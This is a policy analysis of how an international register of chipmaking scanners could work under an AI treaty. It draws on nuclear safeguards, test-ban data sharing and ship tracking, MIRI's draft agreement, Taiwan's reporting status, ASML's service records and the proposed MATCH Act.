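Two groups of countries have put a regional body between the operators and the IAEA. The older body is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which covers the whole European Union. Operators report to the European Commission, which employs its own inspectors and passes the accounts on to the IAEA. Joint inspections, shared equipment and joint training with Euratom have saved the IAEA resources, according to Cooley and Moran. Argentina and Brazil set up the other body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants.

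Both bodies make it harder for a state to falsify its own accounts, because people from other countries see the figures first. An EU authority for scanners would be useful for the same reason. Without one, the Netherlands alone would have to police ASML, its most valuable company, whose exports would make up most of the register. The European Commission also has a stake in ASML's success, but it answers to 26 other governments as well.

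ABACC is the more interesting model for the United States and China because it was designed for two rivals. American inspectors would have good reason to examine Chinese fabs closely, as Chinese inspectors would American ones, but they would also learn what each side most wants to hide from the other. Argentina and Brazil were winding down their rivalry when they founded ABACC, and neither was trying to cripple the other's nuclear industry. The United States is restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment, and a Chinese official could reasonably expect it to use its inspectors' findings in the next round of export controls.

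### The two countries that never had to join

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) to accept safeguards. All five have signed "voluntary-offer" agreements, in which the state decides which civilian facilities to put forward and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. Some of this cooperation is substantial. In 2021, for example, the United States asked the IAEA to consider monitoring plutonium on its way to permanent underground disposal, and the two have since installed surveillance and measurement equipment at the shipping facility.

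The accounts are still less complete once material enters one of these countries. If a Canadian company sends uranium to Japan, the IAEA can trace it from Canada's accounts to Japan's. If the uranium goes to a nuclear-weapon state that will not put it under safeguards, Canada only has to arrange for the recipient to confirm within three months that it arrived.

The NPT's safeguards exist to show that countries without nuclear weapons are not making any, so there was little point in requiring them of the United States or China. Under an AI treaty, these are the two countries whose compliance the others would most want to check. Both know how to keep national accounts of nuclear material, but neither has ever accepted a duty to declare all of it to the IAEA and let inspectors search for anything left out.

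France is a partial exception. As a member of Euratom, it has to account for its civilian nuclear material to the European Commission and admit the Commission's inspectors, although material for defence is exempt. So a nuclear-weapon state can accept compulsory accounting, but in this case the inspectors come from a union that France helped to found and whose rules it helps to write. If a scanner treaty copied the defence exemption, a government could declare a fab military and take its scanners off the register.

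The nuclear precedent is stronger for the other countries involved. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have had comprehensive safeguards agreements for decades, and their officials and companies are used to foreign inspectors. Together they make or own a large share of the world's advanced scanners. If they adopted nuclear-style accounts, Dutch and Japanese export reports would cover every scanner the United States and China imported from then on, even if those two countries declared nothing. The secretariat would know which scanners had entered each country, but not what happened to them afterwards.

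### Who would report for Taiwan?

Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips that a register without its scanners would be of little use. But Beijing claims the island, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it could not join a UN-style treaty under its own name.

The IAEA has worked around the same problem since 1971. Taiwan had ratified the NPT in 1970, but in December 1971 the IAEA's Board recognised the government in Beijing as the only representative of China. That same month Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA signed a three-way agreement, INFCIRC/158. The United States had supplied Taiwan with nuclear technology and had the right to inspect how Taiwan used it. Under the agreement, the United States suspended its inspections and the IAEA took them over. The arrangement continued after Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984.

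In practice, Taiwan now reports much as a state does. The IAEA counts 191 states with safeguards agreements, with a footnote that reads "And Taiwan, China". It attaches the same footnote to its counts of states that send their declarations through its secure online portal (127) and states in which it has equipment (59). In a second footnote, the IAEA says that the names and numbers in the report do not imply any opinion about a territory's legal status.

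A scanner treaty could use a similar formula. Taiwan's authority would report directly to the secretariat, and a supplier government would sign as the third party. The Netherlands would be the obvious choice, because it licenses the export of ASML's scanners and could make those licences conditional on inspections in Taiwan. The United States could also sign, but China would probably find the Dutch easier to accept.

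China might instead insist on doing Taiwan's reporting. This would be consistent with its legal position, but Taiwan would have to give Beijing the location and status of its most valuable machines, and it is hard to imagine any government in Taipei agreeing. Beijing had a reason to tolerate the nuclear formula, since inspections made it harder for Taiwan to build a bomb. It has no equally strong reason to let Taiwan keep its chip records from Beijing. Even if Beijing let Taiwan report directly to the secretariat, China, as a party to the treaty, would expect some of its citizens to work there, so Taiwan would want to know which staff could open its file.

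## What would an international secretariat hold, and who could see it?

Taiwan and other parties would ask who could see their files. Every national authority would have to report its scanners to somebody, and an international secretariat could handle those reports in different ways. The IAEA keeps each government's files closed to other governments. The organisation behind the nuclear test ban shares its data with all members. The international system for tracking ships leaves the data with national centres and relays questions between them. MIRI's draft AI agreement would give everything to the United States and China.

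### Closed files or shared data?

IAEA staff read the accounts that national authorities send in. Other governments generally don't see these accounts; they mostly receive the IAEA's conclusions and have to decide how far to trust them. INFCIRC/153 bars the IAEA from passing what it learns about one state to another, but the IAEA's Board of Governors may see specific details when it needs them, and the IAEA may publish summaries if the Board and the states concerned agree. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, and MIRI's commentary on its own draft adds that staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

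The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), by contrast, shares its data with its member states. More than 300 monitoring facilities send it measurements of tremors in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna processes the measurements and passes them to member states in both raw and analysed form. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the data belong to the members, which have a right to see all of them. The centre sends out automatic lists one, four and six hours after an event, and a version checked by analysts within two days. It leaves each government to judge whether the event was a nuclear test.

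Governments still choose who has access. CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal* explains that each signatory nominates its users through diplomatic channels. Outside researchers must sign a confidentiality contract and get only the data they need for an approved project. Equal access is also less useful to a country without experts. CTBTO (2026) describes a programme, National Data Centres for All, that aims to give every signatory the capacity to analyse the data.

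Shared access would let any party to a scanner treaty reconcile the records itself. A Dutch official could compare ASML's exports with the importers' declarations without asking permission. But scanner records describe the inside of a company's factory, so they are more sensitive than the seismic data shared under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which several countries can collect for themselves. That treaty has 187 signatories (CTBTO, 2025). If as many governments could read a scanner register, its secrecy would depend on the least careful of them. South Korea would have to show Samsung's and SK hynix's files to every competitor's government, and to North Korea if it joined. Shared access would work better for national totals, most of which rivals can already estimate.

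The test ban has never entered into force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its data centre has been running provisionally for over two decades. A scanner secretariat could likewise start collecting records from willing governments before a treaty took effect.

### An exchange that cannot read its messages

Ship tracking shows how a central body can run a system without holding the data. Under the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, ships report their positions every six hours to a data centre chosen by their flag state, the country that registers them. The system is called Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT), and according to EMSA's *LRIT International Data Exchange* it has operated since July 2009. When another government wants to know where a ship is:

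1. It asks its own data centre.
2. That centre sends the request to the International LRIT Data Exchange.
3. The exchange forwards the request to the centre that holds the ship's data.
4. The holding centre checks a plan, kept by the IMO, that lists which governments are entitled to what, and sends its answer back through the exchange.

A coastal state, for example, can ask for the positions of ships within 1,000 nautical miles of its coast. IMO's *Revised Performance Standards and Functional Requirements for the Long-Range Identification and Tracking* (2008) requires that the exchange be unable to archive, view or access the position reports. The exchange keeps only message headers, for billing and audits. An independent coordinator audits the exchange and the data centres every year. The IMO has since revised these standards, but its *Long-range identification and tracking (LRIT)* still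 describes an exchange that neither processes nor stores the messages' contents.

The original plan also had an international data centre for countries that didn't want to run their own. IMO members put it on hold because setting one up raised too many issues, according to Port Technology's *Are we there yet?*, and those countries had to make other arrangements. Finding a host for the exchange seems to have been easier. The United States agreed to provide it on an interim basis, according to IMO's technical circular *MSC.1 Circ.1259 Rev.3*. Other governments may have minded an American host less because it could not read the traffic.

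The national authority in Norvale Semiconductor's country would keep the entry for scanner 90417. If the Dutch authority wanted to confirm that the machine had arrived, it would send a question through the exchange and get back "Fab 2, in production". It would learn nothing about Norvale's other machines.

But a scanner treaty would have to catch governments that lie. A ship's transmitter reports automatically, and a coastguard can check the report against its own radar. A scanner doesn't report where it is, so the Dutch would get only what Norvale's authority had put in its file, which it could have entered minutes earlier. They would also have to know which scanner to ask about, since nobody would hold a complete list. And LRIT lets a flag state withhold its ships' positions from coastal states it names. If a scanner treaty copied that clause, China and the United States could legally refuse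 to answer each other.

### Two governments in charge

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* places its secretariat, called the Coalition Technical Body, under an Executive Council. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, who can add others. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General and approves inspections of suspected sites. It can act only by consensus, and each member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. MIRI's commentary compares the Council to the IAEA's Board, but the Board has 35 members, none with a veto.

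The register in Article V covers AI chips and is updated every 90 days. Parties must put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility and send the Technical Body their first list of the chips within 120 days. Before moving chips, a party must give 14 days' notice and wait for the Technical Body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body certifies its destruction.

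The draft has no such register for scanners. It classes lithography machines as chip manufacturing equipment, along with machines for etching, testing, packaging and other steps. Article VI requires the Technical Body to authorise and track every transfer of this equipment. Each transfer also needs the Council's consensus, based on the risk that the recipient will divert the machine or leave the agreement, whereas chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval.

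Article VI therefore tracks scanners that move, but most stay where they are installed. The Technical Body would monitor chip factories and presumably see the machines inside, but no clause requires a party to list them. This omission would matter most if a country left the treaty. Article XV gives a departing party 12 months to hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment, and nobody could confirm that it had complied without knowing what it owned.

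The draft also leaves a gap by separating AI chips from other advanced chips. Article VI does not restrict parties from transferring equipment for non-AI advanced chips to each other, but the same scanners can make both. A chipmaker could buy a scanner to make phone processors and switch it to AI chips a year later. A scanner register would therefore need to cover machines based on what they can print, regardless of what the buyer says it will make.

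### Applying the chip rules to scanners

Much of Article V would carry over easily. The 120-day deadline looks manageable, because chipmakers know which scanners they have. The rule on certified destruction would provide proof that a scanner reported as scrapped no longer existed. Negotiators would have to drop the minimum size, since even one missing scanner could matter, and replace the field for how chips are connected with fields for upgrades and operating status. They would also need to soften the ban on salvaging parts without permission, or a fab that took a lens or a motor from a retired scanner would break the agreement.

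The Council's consensus rule would be much harder to accept. ASML sold more than three EUV and immersion scanners a week in 2025. The rule would let China delay a delivery to Intel and the United States delay one to SMIC. TSMC would need Beijing's consent for every new scanner. The rule also covers transfers within a country, so Intel would need Beijing's consent to move a scanner from Oregon to Arizona. The Netherlands and Japan could still refuse an export but could no longer approve one alone.

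China would gain more than the United States from this rule, at least at first. The United States and its allies already decide which scanners China can buy, while China has no comparable say over deliveries to American fabs. MIRI's commentary doesn't discuss how the veto would work between two countries that each want the other to have fewer scanners.

Under Article X, the Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates that bears on compliance, including declarations, registers, monitoring data and inspection results. It may not filter or withhold any of it. MIRI reasons that each country will insist on checking the other for itself, using its own intelligence services. That seems right, since an American president or a Chinese leader is unlikely to rely on international officials' summaries for national security.

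But sending everything to both governments undermines other parts of the same article. Article X requires precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, requires inspectors to pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, and protects whistleblowers' identities. An engineer who told the Technical Body about a hidden fab in China would have to hope that this protection took priority over China's right to see the report. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how intelligence agencies voluntarily tip off the IAEA about suspected secret sites. An American agency would also hesitate to send a tip about a Chinese fab if Beijing would read it too.

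The draft protects the code and data for AI training runs more carefully. Under Article IV, Technical Body staff can examine them only under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors may not carry away any data or storage devices. Scanner records could have the same protection. American and Chinese officials could read them in the Technical Body's offices but not take copies.

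### Who gains and who loses?

| Rule | Who could read the entry for scanner 90417? | Who decides whether a country is complying? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | The secretariat's staff | The secretariat and its board |
| Test ban | Every member government | Each member government |
| LRIT | A government entitled to ask about that scanner | Each government, from the answers it gets |
| MIRI draft | The Technical Body, the United States and China | The Executive Council, after the two have made their own assessments |

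The IAEA's rule would suit Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands best, because they could prove their compliance without showing their chipmakers' plans to the United States or China. China would also benefit, because American officials could not use its declarations to choose targets for export controls. Washington and Beijing would each have to trust the secretariat's word about the other, which is the problem that Article X is meant to solve.

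Under the test ban's rule, countries with no scanners would benefit most, since they would see everyone else's records and reveal nothing of their own. Countries with leading-edge fabs would reveal the most. LRIT's rule would protect every owner, including one that was hiding a violation.

MIRI's rule would give the United States and China the information each most lacks. The United States would learn how many immersion scanners China has, where they are and which ones work. China would see the most advanced fabs in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The draft suggests that Taiwan take part through an arrangement like its existing one with the IAEA. But if Taiwan's declarations went to the Technical Body, the body would pass them on to Beijing under Article X, so Taiwan would have little reason to care which staff could open its file.

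South Korea would be in a similar position. Its memory chip makers, Samsung and SK hynix, compete with Micron in the United States and several state-backed firms in China. The American and Chinese governments would see how fast the Korean companies were expanding, but South Korea would have no right to see American or Chinese records. The Council may share sensitive information with parties it invites to its discussions, but it chooses whom to invite.

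Arms control offers some support for disclosure between rivals. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely more sensitive than the address of a fab. But each received the other's secrets in exchange, whereas third countries would get none in return for what they disclosed under Article X. Negotiators could narrow the clause so that the United States and China received each other's files but saw a third country's record only if a serial number failed to match. However, that would make it harder for each to look for a fab that the other had hidden abroad.

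Another way to deal with distrust of China would be to leave it out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks an international AI agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of worries about Chinese espionage. He proposes that the allies keep a registry of advanced AI chips, which could start with reports from only six companies. He acknowledges that China could see this as hostile and that other countries might resent being told which chips they may buy. A similar register for scanners could record everything the allies sold to China, but it would contain no declarations from Chinese fabs and no Chinese-made scanners. It would therefore be closer to an export-control database than a treaty register.

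### Whose secretariat would it be?

Access rules depend on the people who apply them. In MIRI's draft, the Director-General serves a four-year term, can serve a second, and needs the approval of both Council members each time. The draft doesn't cover what happens if the members can't agree on a candidate. A Director-General who wants a second term would be reluctant to accuse either member of hiding scanners.

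Only Council members pay for the regular budget, and they adopt it by consensus. With only two members, either could leave the Technical Body short of money by refusing to pay or to approve the budget. The IAEA charges all its members, so losing one contribution does less damage, although a large contributor still has influence. A scanner secretariat should probably charge all its members too, since its running costs would be small compared with the price of a single EUV scanner.

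The draft does not set rules on the nationality of the Technical Body's general staff. The IAEA's statute bars staff from taking instructions from any government, but such a rule won't reassure a chipmaker whose file is open to a rival's former official. The IAEA also needs a state's consent before assigning an inspector to it. A scanner treaty could extend this requirement to the people who handle records. Only a small team would have access to each country's file, the country could object to any member, and the system would log each access. These measures would protect Taiwan reasonably well from a single spy, provided that the head of the secretariat could not quietly change the team.

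The draft also doesn't say where the Technical Body would have its offices. The choice matters even if nobody breaks the rules, because the host government controls visas, electricity and telephone lines. The Hague has experience hosting the chemical weapons inspectorate, but ASML is based in the Netherlands. Vienna would probably raise fewer objections, since it hosts the IAEA and the CTBTO, and Austria has no scanner manufacturer to protect.

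The secretariat's files would need legal immunity wherever its offices were, and the draft has no clause granting it. The UN's 1946 Convention on Privileges and Immunities makes UN archives "inviolable wherever located", and the IAEA has a similar agreement. Police in the host country may not search such archives, and a court may not order the organisation to hand them over. This would stop a chipmaker from using a lawsuit to obtain a rival's file, or an export-control office from demanding the list of Chinese fabs.

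Inviolability protects an organisation's files only from governments that respect it, so it would not keep out a hacker. Nor does it cover a copy that a government has received and now controls. Once the Technical Body had sent the register to Washington and Beijing, each copy would be subject to the laws and orders of the country that held it. Inviolability would therefore do little to keep the records confidential under MIRI's rule. It would be most valuable under the IAEA's rule, where the secretariat keeps what it receives.

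### One complete ledger, and one complete target

The best argument for a central secretariat is that it could match records across borders. Suppose the Netherlands exports a scanner to country A, which reports selling it to country B five years later, but B has no record of it. Each country's file looks fine on its own, and the gap appears only when someone compares the two. Similarly, if two countries both list scanner 90417, at least one entry is false, but neither country could tell from its own file.

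With 20 countries, a secretariat would need only 20 reports, all in the same format, to do this matching. If governments did it among themselves, they would have to compare records across 190 pairs of countries, and tracing a scanner that passed through three countries would require three governments to cooperate.

The same completeness would make the secretariat an attractive target, and anyone who got into its system could copy the whole register in a second. Even if ASML had sold EUV and immersion scanners at its 2025 rate for 20 years, the register would have fewer than 4,000 entries. At a kilobyte each, they would take up about as much space as one photograph on a phone. The test ban's network, by contrast, carries more than 30 gigabytes of data a day, and a thief would struggle to take all of it unnoticed.

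The secretariat could reduce the damage by collecting less. The test ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, allows the organisation to request only the information it needs for its work. A scanner secretariat needs serial numbers, holders and sites to match records, but it could probably leave each machine's running hours for inspectors to check at the fab.

Slow decisions are a weaker objection to a central register, because filing a report about a new scanner doesn't require a vote. The delays in MIRI's draft would come from making two rival governments approve each transfer, and a treaty could have a register without letting the same institution control sales. In emergencies, the draft lets the Director-General change the limits on AI training, chip clusters and research for 30 days without the Council's approval, but not the definition of chipmaking equipment, so adding a new type of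 scanner would take longer.

Capture by the leading members is a more serious problem, because it could make a correct register useless. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement between themselves, and other parties could only make recommendations. Inspections of suspected sites also need the Council's consensus, so if the Technical Body found a scanner missing in the United States or China and suspected a secret fab, that country could veto the inspection. The procedure would otherwise suit scanners well. Inspectors must get access within 24 hours, and officials can search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, so a scanner the size of a bus would be hard to remove unnoticed.

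## Could the manufacturers keep the records?

Even a government that would veto an inspection has to let in the engineers who repair its scanners. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that American officials need Beijing's permission to check equipment in a Chinese fab. A visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the officials. ASML's engineers, by contrast, come at the fab's request. If each scanner were serviced twice a year, a fleet of 300 immersion scanners would need about 600 visits a year, many of them by ASML's own staff. A treaty inspectorate is unlikely to get into Chinese fabs that often.

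ASML could therefore fill in much of a register from what it already knows. But other governments might not believe the company, as it found in June 2026 when US officials suspected that an EUV scanner had reached China.

### What ASML knows after a sale

ASML builds each scanner, ships it and installs it in the customer's fab, so it already has the machine's serial number, model, holder and site. It learns more through servicing, since an order for spare parts suggests that a machine is still running, and the sale of a software upgrade leaves a record of what the machine can now do. ASML also reports that 95% of its old machines are still in use, which suggests that it tracks them for decades, though such a round figure could be an estimate.

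EUV scanners also send information back over a data connection. ASML told officials in Washington that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its EUV fleet, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). There is less public evidence about immersion scanners. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) describes a stream of machine data from them that even the fabs cannot see. The writer is anonymous, claims 30 years' experience in lithography and is arguing against a ban on servicing, so this is a useful lead but not firm evidence.

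ASML's service contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how much the company may share. Chipmakers surely insist on secrecy about anything that would help a rival work out their recipes, such as the number of exposures a scanner makes each day. A treaty would probably have to oblige each party to pass a law requiring manufacturers to report certain fields whatever their contracts say. The law could cover each scanner's serial number, model, site and last service date, and leave out the machine data.

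Nikon would have to report too, because it made most of the immersion scanners that ASML didn't. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply-chain executive whose clients include major Chinese chipmakers says that most production lines in China still use ASML or Nikon machines, even if they are older models. Nikon probably has the same kinds of sales and installation records as ASML. But ASML's claims of constant monitoring are about its EUV scanners, and Nikon may not be able to monitor old immersion scanners as closely. Canon sells neither EUV nor immersion scanners, so it would have little to report unless the treaty covered older types.

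### The dispute of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's leaders that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China, Bloomberg reported on 19 June. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) quotes the company's reply: "ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China". The company said it had not shipped any component, module or equipment specially designed for one to China either. It also pointed out that an EUV scanner is about the size of a school bus, weighs some 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so moving one unnoticed, let alone running it, would be close to impossible.

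After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML prepared a paper titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" and circulated it in Washington. It listed 314 EUV scanners in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. ASML also wrote that customers cannot move an EUV scanner without the company's help, because the machines need special handling.

Senior US officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that ASML was not acting in good faith and had sent EUV-related equipment to China, including specialised transport equipment. ASML denied this. The officials would not show their evidence, which they called sensitive, and did not say they had proof of a working machine.

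The public record mostly favours ASML. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants much tighter controls on the company, wrote in 2026 that the policy of keeping EUV out of China "has held". Within days of the Bloomberg story, Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, described a rumour that people had ridiculed. But ridiculing the rumour did not test whether it was true, and no published evidence has settled the question.

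ASML's word did not end the dispute, partly because the company was both the main witness and a suspect. If no customer can move an EUV scanner without ASML, a customer could not have smuggled one out alone, but this would not reassure an official who thinks ASML might have helped.

The reported figures were also totals, which add up to 340 machines. An outsider could compare that number with the EUV sales in ASML's annual reports. A match would suggest that ASML had counted every machine, but it would not show where each one was. A search for individual machines could reasonably start with the 26 decommissioned ones, since a scanner that has left service gets less attention and its parts may still be useful.

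Inspectors could have answered part of the question without entering China. If they had found all 314 working scanners where ASML said they were, and proof of what had happened to the other 26, they would have known that no complete EUV scanner in ASML's records was in China. The inspectors would still have needed a second source for the number built, such as delivery records from Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics. A register would be useful here, because its entries for other countries would help to show that no scanners were in China.

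A register of whole scanners would not have resolved the accusation about components, because it does not list them. It also would not have covered a machine that China built itself. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a Chinese EUV prototype that has yet to produce chips. Signs of EUV work in China could conceivably have come from such a project, without any ASML scanner.

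### Where ASML loses track

ASML's case was strongest for EUV scanners, which are few, closely watched and, according to the company, all outside China. The immersion scanners in Chinese fabs are harder to track, and even their number is uncertain.

The Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants to ban all sales of immersion scanners to China, has published a more precise estimate than AEI's "several hundred". It counts 343 delivered since 2012, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). Of these, 270 are ASML's NXT:1980i, 22 are the NXT:2050i, six are the NXT:2000i and 45 are other kinds. No outsider knows how many still run. The anonymous engineer's figure of 350 in operation is close to the CTS count, but both may draw on the same information, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

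CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 179 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 2025, roughly half the fleet. The Netherlands has required export licences for that model only since September 2024, so the Dutch government may have no licence files for most of the older half. ASML's own records of those scanners are probably the best outside China.

ASML could quickly replace these estimates with an actual count. It has corrected outside reports before. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) was updated after ASML explained that its words had been mistranslated. The 600 machines were its target for yearly production capacity worldwide.

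A count of deliveries goes out of date when a chipmaker resells a scanner. ASML will find out if the new owner asks it to service the machine, but if the owner hires another firm, ASML's records may still show the old address. ASML has said that customers need its help to move a machine, but it was talking about EUV scanners, and an immersion scanner may be easier to move without ASML.

Independent repair firms can also change what a scanner does. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and engineers from other companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites the story as evidence that this work improved the scanners enough to sustain 7-nanometre production of smartphone and AI chips. ASML's records of an upgraded scanner would still have the right serial number and perhaps the right address, but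 the description of the machine would be wrong. Greater speed would matter as well as greater precision, because making 300 scanners 10% faster would give China the equivalent of 30 more machines without any imports.

To catch this, the treaty would have to track some parts as well as the scanners. Manufacturers could supply serial numbers for a few parts that are expensive and hard to copy, such as lenses and wafer stages (the moving tables that hold the wafer). Inspectors could then compare the parts in a working scanner with the factory's list. They would also need to know what happened to the usable parts from scrapped machines, wherever those machines had been.

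ASML's data would not cover scanners from other manufacturers. If Shanghai Aishengna delivers the 25 or so immersion scanners it plans for 2026 and 2027, and imports add nothing to CTS's count, its scanners will make up about 7% of China's immersion scanners by the end of 2027. The share could grow quickly after that. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to mass-produce immersion scanners in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. But @lithos_graphein thinks even 2030 is too early for China to make the immersion models it cannot now import.

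Aishengna would presumably keep good records of its own machines, but those records would be no use for reconciliation. The Chinese state owns the company and would also run the national authority that declared the scanners.

### What would the MATCH Act do to the records?

A bill before the US Congress would cut off much of ASML's information about China. Members of both parties introduced the bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, on 2 April 2026. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers would have 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the United States could apply its own export rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML would have to stop delivering scanners to China, maintaining those already there, and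 supplying them with software updates and parts.

The House committee describes the servicing ban as covering controlled equipment in China's advanced fabs. @lithos_graphein writes that the Senate version would cut off servicing for immersion scanners, without limiting this to advanced fabs. Under either version, ASML would stop visiting the fabs that matter most to an AI treaty.

| Field in the register | While ASML services the scanner | After servicing ends |
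| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number and model | Known from the factory | The same on paper, but other firms may have changed the machine |
| Holder and site | Confirmed at each visit | Last known address |
| Status | Visible from visits and parts orders | Unknown |
| Upgrades | Known if ASML fitted them | Unknown |
| Date of last check | Usually within about six months | Fixed at ASML's last visit |

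A scanner's data connection might stay open for a while, but the fab would have little reason to maintain it for a company that could no longer help. Within about six months, most of ASML's entries for the affected fabs would be older than a normal service interval, and after two or three years they would be only a historical record.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) makes a serious case for the ban, arguing that denying maintenance would force China to divide its few top lithography engineers between repairing old machines and developing new ones. Some scanners would probably break down. A treaty's members might welcome a smaller working fleet, but nobody outside China could easily tell which machines had failed and which someone else was repairing. @lithos_graphein thinks that Aishengna would take over the servicing, learn from the machine data and use it to build better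 scanners. According to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, also says the act would speed up Chinese competitors. He has sales to protect, but both sides could be right, since the ban could slow chip production at first and still leave China with a stronger scanner industry later.

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill by mid-October. Supporters have attached the act to the Senate's bill, and the two chambers still have to agree on a single text.

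The Dutch government wants the act dropped. In November it formally rejected the proposal, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On 4 December Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

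The Dutch are objecting to American control over their exports for reasons unrelated to the register, but if they succeed, ASML will keep the access that makes its records useful. If Congress passes the ban, treaty negotiators could ask for an exemption that lets ASML's engineers visit a scanner to confirm its serial number, parts and condition without repairing it. But a fab admits engineers because it wants its machine fixed. Engineers who couldn't make repairs would effectively be inspectors, and China could delay their visits as it could those of any other inspectors.

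### Whose orders would ASML follow?

ASML has a lot of business to lose in China. Its servicing revenue there is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and IO+ puts the total Chinese sales at risk from the MATCH Act at up to $9 billion. If ASML reported that a Chinese customer had moved a scanner to an undeclared fab, it could lose that customer and give Washington another reason to restrict its sales. Hiding the move would be riskier in the long run, because ASML depends on export licences and governments' trust. The conflict of interest hardly matters for routine entries, but it matters most in rare cases like this one, which the register exists to catch.

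ASML might also be too eager to report a Nikon or Aishengna scanner missing, because that would embarrass a competitor, so it should not judge whether its rivals' records are complete. A manufacturer that kept all the records would also see its competitors' customer lists. No manufacturer could fairly keep everyone's records, though each could supply its own.

Even an honest company has to obey the law where it operates. In late 2023 the Dutch government partly revoked an ASML licence covering shipments of two DUV models to China, and it could presumably demand the company's records too. American officials could also apply pressure in several ways, because ASML's scanners contain US technology and the company has large operations in the United States. Congress has already published some of the industry's customer data. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*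 analyses sales by ASML and other toolmakers to restricted and state-owned Chinese customers, and finds that from 2022 to 2024 each company more than doubled the share of its worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned firms. A Chinese chipmaker could reasonably expect its scanner records to end up in a similar report.

China can apply pressure as well. Under decrees it issued in 2026, it could severely punish a foreign firm for breaking a contract to obey another country's sanctions, according to IO+. If the US government ordered ASML to hand over its Chinese service records, and a Chinese customer's contract required ASML to keep them secret, the company might have to break one country's rules to follow the other's.

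An international secretariat could refuse such an order if the treaty made its archives inviolable. ASML has no comparable immunity, and moving its servers to a neutral country would not provide it, because a court can order the company to produce files wherever it stores them. The treaty could protect the copy that ASML sends to a secretariat, but the original would remain an ordinary business record that courts and export-control offices could demand and thieves could steal, as they have stolen from ASML before.

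Custody by a manufacturer is even harder to accept if the manufacturer can switch the machines off. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV scanners remotely if China invaded Taiwan. The report does not show that ASML could do the same to the immersion scanners in China, but a Chinese fab manager who had read it would have good reason to distrust any outside connection. If the fab disconnected a scanner, ASML could not tell whether the machine had been moved, had broken down or had simply gone offline.

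One partial remedy is a data diode, which lets information flow in only one direction. A scanner connected through one could report that it was running but could not receive a command to stop through that connection. ASML would still need to deliver software updates, and one of those could contain a hidden shutdown command. The fab's engineers could examine each update before installing it, but only if ASML let them read its closely guarded code.

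## Who has leaked such data before?

Thieves have stolen from ASML, and international inspectorates and governments have lost secrets too. Some of these cases are proven, some are only alleged, and one was a failed attempt. The case closest to a leaked scanner register happened in 2009, when the US government accidentally published its draft declaration of civilian nuclear sites on the internet.

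### What the rules require

Besides keeping each state's files from other governments, the IAEA must maintain a "stringent regime" under the Additional Protocol to protect commercial and industrial secrets. This includes rules on handling documents, employing staff and dealing with breaches, which the Board approves and periodically reviews. A state can keep its most sensitive plant designs in the country instead of sending them to Vienna. IAEA inspectors then study them there, and the documents stay under seal, normally at the plant.

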